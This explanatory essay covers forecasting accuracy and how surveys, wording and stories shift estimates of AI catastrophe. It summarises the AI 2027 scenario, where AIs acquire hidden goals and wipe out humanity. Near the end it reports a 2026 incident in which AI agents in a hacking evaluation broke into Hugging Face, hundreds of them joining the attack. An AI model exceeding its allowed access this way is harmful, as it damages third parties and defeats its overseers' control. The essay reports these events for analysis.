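For a yes-or-no question, spreading probability evenly means giving each answer 50%. Whether a forecast of 50% scores better than a low one depends on how often strange predictions come true and how we score the forecasts.

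The squared-error score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.5², or 0.25. Suppose another forecaster gives 2.3% to every strange prediction. (Skilled forecasters gave that figure in 2022 to something AI achieved three years later.) She scores almost nothing when a prediction fails and 0.977², or about 0.95, when one comes true. If a share f of the predictions come true:

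**average score = f × 0.977² + (1 − f) × 0.023²**

This reaches 0.25 when f is about 26%, so she beats "I don't know" unless more than about 26% of strange predictions come true.

The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecast of 50% always gets a penalty of 0.69. A forecast of 2.3% gets 0.02 when the prediction fails and 3.77 when it comes true, so the break-even point falls to about 18%. The table also gives the break-even point for other probabilities.

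| Probability given to every strange prediction | Break-even share, squared error | Break-even share, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 27% |
| 2.3% | 26% | 18% |
| One in a million | 25% | 5% |

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore a strong one. Unless the laughter expressed extreme confidence, the claim requires something like a fifth or a quarter of the ideas people laughed at to succeed, not just a few.

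Dismissing an idea too confidently can still be a serious mistake. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines someone who gives 1% to absurd-sounding predictions when a tenth of them come true. Over ten predictions, one of them true, we can compare forecasters by multiplying the probabilities they gave to what happened, with a higher product being better. The product is 0.0091 for someone who always says 1%, 0.039 for someone who says 10%, and 0.00098 for someone who says 50%, meaning "I don't know". The 1% forecaster does about four times worse than the 10% forecaster, but about nine times better than the 50% forecaster.

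A strange prediction often describes one of many things that could happen, so someone who doesn't know whether it will come true may reasonably give it a probability well below 50%.

### Famous mistakes on both sides

In 1913, American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for selling shares in his Radio Telephone Company. They cited his "absurd and deliberately misleading" statements that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. In 1915, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor started up in Chicago nine years later.

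Bold predictions have failed just as badly. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do only a small part of it. In 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years, medical progress would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He wrote that it was already adding almost half a year each year, but the programmer Dan Luu points out that the American figure was about 0.2 years. More recently, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The blog post *2025 in AI predictions* rates this prediction as mostly false.

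We can't learn from stories like these how often strange predictions come true. People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong, and nobody has a reason to repeat the thousands of correct dismissals of useless inventions. Strange predictions that failed and were forgotten don't get counted either. If 50 of 1,000 absurd predictions came true, and people remember 40 of those successes but only 10 of the failures, then 80% of the remembered predictions came true, although the real rate was 5%. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that his examples were selected in this way, and another quoted "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown", Carl Sagan's reply to people who compare themselves with mocked geniuses.

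Simon's mistake was partly about the date. *Futurism's Track Record* claims that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what technology will make possible, and that futurists judge this better but often expect it too soon. These claims are impressions from reading old predictions, not findings from a systematic survey. If they are right, it can be reasonable to give a strange technology a low probability of arriving by the date its enthusiasts name and a much higher probability of arriving eventually.

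### Scoring the futurists

To find out how often strange-sounding predictions come true, someone has to collect predictions without knowing how they turned out. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) describes an attempt by Arb Research, which he had asked to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. He chose them because they had thought about future technology but were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right.

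Arb spent about eight weeks searching 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews, which covered about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction. Scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

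| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct | Share of difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that the common cold would end and in another that people would still be searching for a cure. Some of his correct predictions were safe ones, such as that nobody would travel through time.

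Together, the three writers were right about 25 of 62 difficult predictions, or 40%. That is well above both break-even points, so a sceptic who gave each prediction a 2.3% chance would have done worse than someone who said "I don't know". If we count the 12 ambiguous difficult predictions as failures, the rate is still 34%. On Heinlein's predictions alone, the sceptic would have done much better than the person who said "I don't know".

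These figures support Yudkowsky's claim less than they seem to, because a difficult prediction isn't necessarily an absurd one. A prediction could get a 4 for being oddly detailed. Some of the correct predictions were that nothing very exciting would happen. Asimov said that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Clarke wrote in 1950 that the first rockets to explore the planets would fairly certainly orbit them without trying to land, and would perhaps be unmanned. Neither prediction would have sounded absurd to a reader who already expected space travel.

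Karnofsky admits that deciding what counts as a good record is a judgment call. He also had a stake in the answer, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that long-range predictions usually fail.

#### Dan Luu's harsher count

Luu reached a much worse verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid selecting for successes or failures. He scored Kurzweil's predictions as 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's as 3% and Patrick Dixon's as 10%. He gave several others no percentage because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far in the future.

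For comparison, Luu looked at people he remembered as good forecasters, and rated the programmer Steve Yegge at 50% accuracy and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%. Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. Luu accepts that choosing this group from memory could bias the comparison. He concludes that the successful forecasters mostly knew their subjects deeply and learned from past mistakes, while the unsuccessful ones applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything.

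The two counts differ partly because they cover different kinds of people. Professional futurists such as Kurzweil build their reputations on exciting predictions, while Arb looked at what novelists wrote on the side. But even counts of Kurzweil's predictions alone differ widely. One admirer claimed that 86% of them had been correct or essentially correct. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that the admirer had cited and got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other assessments, both of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were false, but almost three times as many of those for 2019 were false as were true.

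Scorers have to decide how much leeway to give vague predictions. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected. People first orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right if he meant spaceflight, but wrong if he meant that ordinary people would take trips to the Moon. If many predictions are this vague, a strict scorer and a generous one could reach very different totals.

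Karnofsky and Luu also draw different lessons from a middling record. Luke Muehlhauser (2017) examined *The Year 2000*, a famous 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Scorers judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, and Muehlhauser considered Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as claiming 90 to 95% confidence. Karnofsky replies that getting 45% of interesting predictions right is useful, however badly the two judged their own accuracy. Squared-error scoring supports both points. Someone who gives a 90% probability to predictions that come true 45% of the time has an average squared error of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A reader who gave the same predictions a 45% probability would have an error slightly below 0.25.

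### What happened in the 2022 tournament?

Futurists seldom give probabilities, so we usually can't check their calibration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, collected probabilities in a tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in short-range tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then.

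Both groups underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probabilities that the groups gave to this and to the scores AI achieved on three tests, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

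| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold level at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, so the questions are not four independent tests. On the olympiad alone, the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters', which is only moderate evidence that the experts understood AI better.

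Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which was 60 times the actual amount.

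We would expect this pattern if forecasters discount technologies that sound like science fiction and trust those that sound sensible, but the tournament didn't test that explanation. Nobody measured how strange the questions seemed to the forecasters, and AI and climate technology differ in many other ways. The forecasters may simply have misjudged how fast each field would move.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters from both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who dismissed every dramatic possibility would therefore have looked like a good forecaster on most questions, despite doing terribly on the olympiad question.

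The participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show whose estimates of the probability of human extinction to trust.

A different survey, whose respondents already expected rapid progress, produced more accurate AI forecasts than the tournament. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two AI tests, too low on two and too high on one. They were forecasting a year or less ahead, compared with three years in the tournament. They expected leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's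 most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test. Many people would have found that idea strange in 2022. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes how much the result shows. Some questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price, which they could copy. Dominus calculates that by August 2026, no forecaster, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

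### AI 2027

Most of these forecasts are about single events. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how superintelligence might arrive. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher), Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, and Romeo Dean helped them. The writer Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates computer programming in early 2027, and China steals its leading model. AI systems then improve themselves so quickly that superintelligence arrives within about a year. The systems have acquired goals of their own, and after seeing warning signs, a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and by 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down slightly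 and makes its AI safe.

Eli Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he and his coauthors on *AI 2027* tried to choose the most likely answer to the big questions but had to add details that were individually unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs have in the story.

He also points out that choosing the most likely event at every step would make a scenario too normal. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary. In any given month, the best guess is that nothing extraordinary will happen. But over three years the chance of at least one such event is:

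**1 − 0.97³⁶ = 67%**

A forecast that nothing strange will happen for three years would then have only a 33% chance of being right, even though its prediction for each month looks sensible.

#### How the authors graded it

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

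One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The authors had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The value of the leading company also grew more slowly than predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep these from dominating the result. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%, and the median 84%.

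*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* graded the story again in summer 2026 and put actual progress at 70 to 90% of the story's pace. Some of the change from the earlier grade came from using a different set of predictions. The update dropped those about test scores in mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and those about computing power in late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. The biggest error was about how many Americans would see AI as a leading problem. The update also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens in the story by mid-2026.

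The authors chose the measures, estimated some of the values and decided how to combine them, so readers have reason to want an independent check. Outsiders have reached different conclusions. wingspan (2025), in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, found that AI agents were behind schedule in July 2025. Later that year, *Checking in on AI-2027* described the summer's predictions as remarkably close, only about a month early. That post lists a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified for a model that the authors scored at 74.5%. A model's score on a test can vary with how much computing it uses, so a grader has to choose which score to count.

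Measuring pace is also a lenient way to grade a forecast, because if an event happens a year late, the forecast counts as slow rather than wrong. Kokotajlo uses this measure to revise a timetable, and it is useful for that, but it can't show whether the forecasters are well calibrated.

Kokotajlo's earlier record is a reason to take him seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praises a forecast that Kokotajlo made in 2021 about the next five years of AI. Its errors included expecting American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, both of which came in 2022. But Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo is well known partly because the 2021 forecast did well, while other people made detailed forecasts that year that nobody has looked at since.

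The graded predictions are also the least strange parts of *AI 2027*. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily and stay under human control would have predicted higher test scores and revenue for 2025 too. The likelihood ratio between that view and the one in *AI 2027* is close to 1 for most of these results, so they provide little evidence about whether AIs will take over.

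## How do stories and question wording change estimates of AI catastrophe?

There are no past AI catastrophes to check an estimate against, so people's estimates may depend heavily on how researchers ask for them and on what people have just read or watched.

The largest known effect comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute attached to its 2022 tournament. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It then asked the same group again, but this time people read the probabilities of about ten events, such as dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) or a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and answered in the form "1 in X". The table shows the median answers.

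| Cause of extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |

The first estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, 2%, is 600,000 times the second, 1 in 30 million. If eight billion people are alive, the first means an expected 160 million deaths and the second about 270. A government that compared costs and benefits would treat AI as an emergency on the first estimate and could reasonably ignore it on the second.

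### Format or examples?

The institute changed the elicitation format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from these results which change lowered the estimates.

Percentages make it awkward to express a very small chance. Someone who answers in whole numbers and thinks extinction is barely conceivable has to choose between 0% and 1%. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" may be more useful for chances below 1%, because percentages would need decimals. But with the "1 in X" format, some people go by the size of the second number and think that a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance. A few people in the survey may have written a huge number for X because they thought the danger was huge.

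The examples may also have worked as anchors, as the figures of 1% and 90% did in Plous's surveys about nuclear war. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview in which Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up. The institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thinks they may be badly miscalibrated, or may have meant only that the risk is very low. In that case, their answers weren't really estimates, and they would have given smaller numbers if the list had included rarer events.

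Researchers could separate the effects of the two changes by adding two more groups, one that gives percentages after seeing the examples and one that fills in "1 in X" without them. They could also replace the rare events with common ones, such as rolling a five on a die.

But examples can make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she had some idea of how stings compare with lightning, whereas nobody has a similar basis for comparing lightning with extinction by AI.

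People may also use a number to express an attitude. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and extinction. When the interviewer asked whether she thought the chance was zero, she said it was more like 15%. To someone who works with small probabilities, 15% is an alarming estimate, but Khan seems to have used it to mean "not very likely".

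Even surveys that ask for percentages disagree. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, more than seven times the 2% from the tournament's survey, although the most common answer was about 1%. The two surveys had different participants, so the gap isn't purely an effect of wording. Still, it is a reason not to treat 2% as the public's real belief and 1 in 30 million as a distortion of it. Many people probably have no estimate in mind until a researcher asks for one.

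### Would experts change their answers too?

The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave their estimates as percentages. When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview, the institute had not yet tried the other format on either group, so nobody knew how much the format affected their answers.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, because many of the experts had thought about their estimates before the tournament and superforecasters are more used to reasoning about probability. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker one would matter. If the other format lowered the experts' final estimate of 3% by a factor of only 100, the estimate would fall to 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300.

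Karger hopes to learn more from risks with known probabilities. Researchers can ask people in several ways how likely death by lightning or by a falling fridge is, and see which way gives the most accurate answers. They could then move on to harder questions, such as the chance of death by lightning 50 years from now. But a format that works for lightning might not work for extinction, because people can't use a base rate to judge a danger that has never happened.

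### What did months of debate change?

Participants first answered in private at the start of the tournament. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The participants then debated for months, and the institute paid cash prizes to those whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. By the end, the median had fallen to 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

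The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates more than halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell only from 12 to 8. Karger doesn't think this amounts to much agreement. He also warns against relying on the statistical significance of the change, because participants who talk to one another don't give independent forecasts, and news about AI during the tournament may have made the experts less worried.

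In some unproductive debates, an expert would cite the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would answer that these were only one philosopher's opinions. In better debates, one participant would point out a fact that another had forgotten. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in their paper on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they were less likely to face an embarrassing result. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term.

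That pattern has a more innocent explanation, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2050s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The researchers also found that the same people overestimated how high other participants' long-term estimates of AI risk would be, which is harder to excuse.

The people who agreed to take part may not have been typical. Karger notes that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't enjoy the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong. If many others stayed away for these reasons, the tournament's median risk estimates were too low for experts in general and too high for superforecasters in general.

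Participants who gave high estimates for AI catastrophe also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is, and adds that some may just be too pessimistic or optimistic. People may also differ in what they count as a small number. This may have happened in Bordalo and colleagues' survey, where participants overestimated both COVID deaths and how common red hair is.

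#### A longer period and a broader outcome

In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people, half inclined to worry about AI and half sceptical. The worried group gave a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates barely moved. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but even the best one they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

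The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes. These included extinction and cases in which AI led to the loss of at least half of the human population and a large fall in well-being. The worried group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics gave it 30%, which reduced the ratio between their estimates from 250 to 1.3.

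The institute again changed both the period and the outcome. But both groups gave about a 90% chance to AI outperforming humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, so they largely agreed that such AI was possible. Karger concludes that they disagreed strongly about when AI would become dangerous. A reader who saw only the catastrophe estimates for 2100 might think the sceptics regarded the whole idea as science fiction.

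### The same danger in different words

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers. It asked some of them how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

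Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second median should not be higher than the first. As with the forecasts about Poland, wording that suggests how the disaster would happen may have raised the estimates.

The difference is smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The averages were 16.2% and 19.4%. Another version of the question asked for the chance of such an outcome within the next 100 years, and its median was 5%, the same as with no time limit. Some researchers may expect any catastrophe to come within a century, and others may not have paid much attention to the limit.

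Wording had a greater effect on forecasts of when AI would become capable enough to do this kind of damage. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can do every job. Someone who expects a catastrophe only after AI reaches that level would see much less danger this century using the answers about occupations than using the answers about tasks.

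Critics have also suspected that unconcerned researchers abandon the survey, leaving the worried ones to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an extreme case in which the least concerned 5% quit before the end and the next least concerned 5% skip the second set of extinction questions. The true medians would then be at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%. This is a good answer to the worry about dropouts, but it can't show how people who ignored the invitation would have answered.

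### Do headlines make people think AI is more dangerous?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best experiments on exposure to stories about AI risk, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three experiments included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines like those in the New York Times.

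In two experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, which could have been due to chance once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect therefore seems real but small.

We can't convert these ratings into probabilities because Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. They later realised that this wording might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. A person can also become more convinced that AI is capable of destroying humanity without thinking it more likely to happen, just as someone can learn that a country has nuclear weapons without expecting it to use them. In later experiments, the researchers added separate questions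 about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but about equal in impact.

The results also bear on Agar and Vilaça's fear that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from other problems they need to worry about. In one experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant difference. In the next experiment, those who read them rated it 0.11 points higher. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, at least immediately after people read a few headlines. They did not test whether years of coverage would divert money or political attention.

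*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. These obstacles might also lower people's estimates of the risk, but the study didn't measure how likely people thought extinction was, and people can take a risk seriously without acting on it.

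#### Naming AI as a danger

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, tested seven news items by showing each to 50 Americans. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that awareness rose by 52% for an item from The Economist and by 48% for each of three others, from CNBC, CNN and Time (an article by Yudkowsky).

The observatory measured awareness by whether people mentioned AI when they listed events that could cause human extinction. A person who has just read that AI might kill everyone will naturally think of it, even if the article seemed ridiculous. The results are therefore good evidence that the items brought AI to mind, but weak evidence that anyone's probability estimate rose.

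The observatory came closer to measuring probability in a related study by also asking Americans and Dutch people for the chance of extinction as a percentage. According to *Paper Summary*, every participant answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. There was no comparison group, so some of any change could come from answering twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Participants became more aware of the danger, but the share who supported military involvement in AI development didn't rise.

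### Vivid stories for experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did a similar survey of 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students who work on AI, and randomly gave each one of four texts. One was from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tells an emotional story about the near future, much as *AI 2027* does. Two were warnings from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

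The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, and none of the texts changed their answers significantly. Even Aschenbrenner's story and the WIRED article produced similar reactions. The experts found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing.

However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing final ratings would probably miss a difference of less than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be more sensitive, but could still miss a change as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. The study is therefore evidence against a large effect of vivid stories on experts, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

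Field measured experts' agreement with statements about AI risk, which can be a poor guide to the probabilities they have in mind. Before reading anything, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both. Those answers are compatible, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance could think that others exaggerate it and still want researchers to work on it. A campaigner could quote the first figure and a sceptic the second without knowing how likely the experts thought a catastrophe was.

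### An evening with the author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, discussed the book at Harvard in March 2026. He argued in a 13-minute talk that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing, before the audience asked questions.

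In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people surveyed at both the beginning and end of the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

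The median makes the change look larger than it was, because it can only jump from one range to the next. In all, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer as before. People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
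| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is direct evidence about probability, which most of the other studies lack. Newcomers started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why they moved further. They may have done so because the arguments were new to them, and updating on a good new argument is not a bias. But an evening of frightening talk could produce the same pattern if people who have heard it many times no longer react to it.

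The survey had no control group, and one of its two authors had written the book and given the talk. Some people may have felt pressure to report a higher estimate after listening to him, although their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall change, which compares the hypothesis that people were more likely to raise their estimates than lower them with the hypothesis that both were equally likely. The ratio doesn't measure how strong the case for AI catastrophe is, or whether the audience's estimates became more accurate.

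The audience's estimates were far above those of AI researchers even before the talk. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from one in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, to which the researchers' median answer was 5%. They attribute part of the difference to who chooses to attend such an event, to the added words about unimpeded companies, and to having people pick a range instead of answering freely.

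The ranges could have affected the estimates a good deal. Only one of the seven options was below 5%, and it was labeled "very unlikely or impossible". "Unlikely" meant 5–20%, and "possible but unlikely" meant 20–40%. Someone like Khan, who starts with a word and looks for a number to match, would have given a high estimate. Anyone who believed the chance was 1 in 30 million had to choose the same option as someone who believed it was 4%.

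The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was also high from the start, and rose from 93% to 96%. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

### Does a resemblance to science fiction make people doubt the danger?

Films might make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine and also easier to laugh at. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Young and Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had watched a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of such films increased opposition among those who watched a lot of science fiction. These results are evidence about policy support rather than probability estimates, since someone can oppose autonomous weapons on moral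 grounds without expecting them to rebel.

Some of Field's experts clearly held the idea's resemblance to fiction against it. When he asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that AI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another dismissed the text they had read as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field suspects that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as *Terminator*, are better known than the technical arguments, even among people who work on AI.

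Many of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly complained that the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction writers' imaginations and not from the state of the technology. One, from the arts and humanities, said that the wonderful stories in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made superintelligence easy to talk about but didn't make it the greatest risk.

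In these remarks, people cite the link with fiction as a reason for doubt, but the link may not have caused their doubt. Someone who disbelieves a claim on technical grounds may still compare it to a bad film. A direct test would give two groups the same argument, mention *Terminator* to only one, and ask both for a probability.

### Opinion after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The incident made a gripping story, but unlike a film, it also provided evidence about how AI agents can behave.

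How far a story about an AI incident should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on what a person expected beforehand. Suppose a woman gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance. If she thinks such an incident had a 60% chance of happening by now in a world heading for catastrophe, and a 30% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2 and her estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If she had expected such an incident in either case, with chances of 90% and 80%, her estimate should rise only to about 5.6%. Seeing the same story again on television should not change her estimate further.

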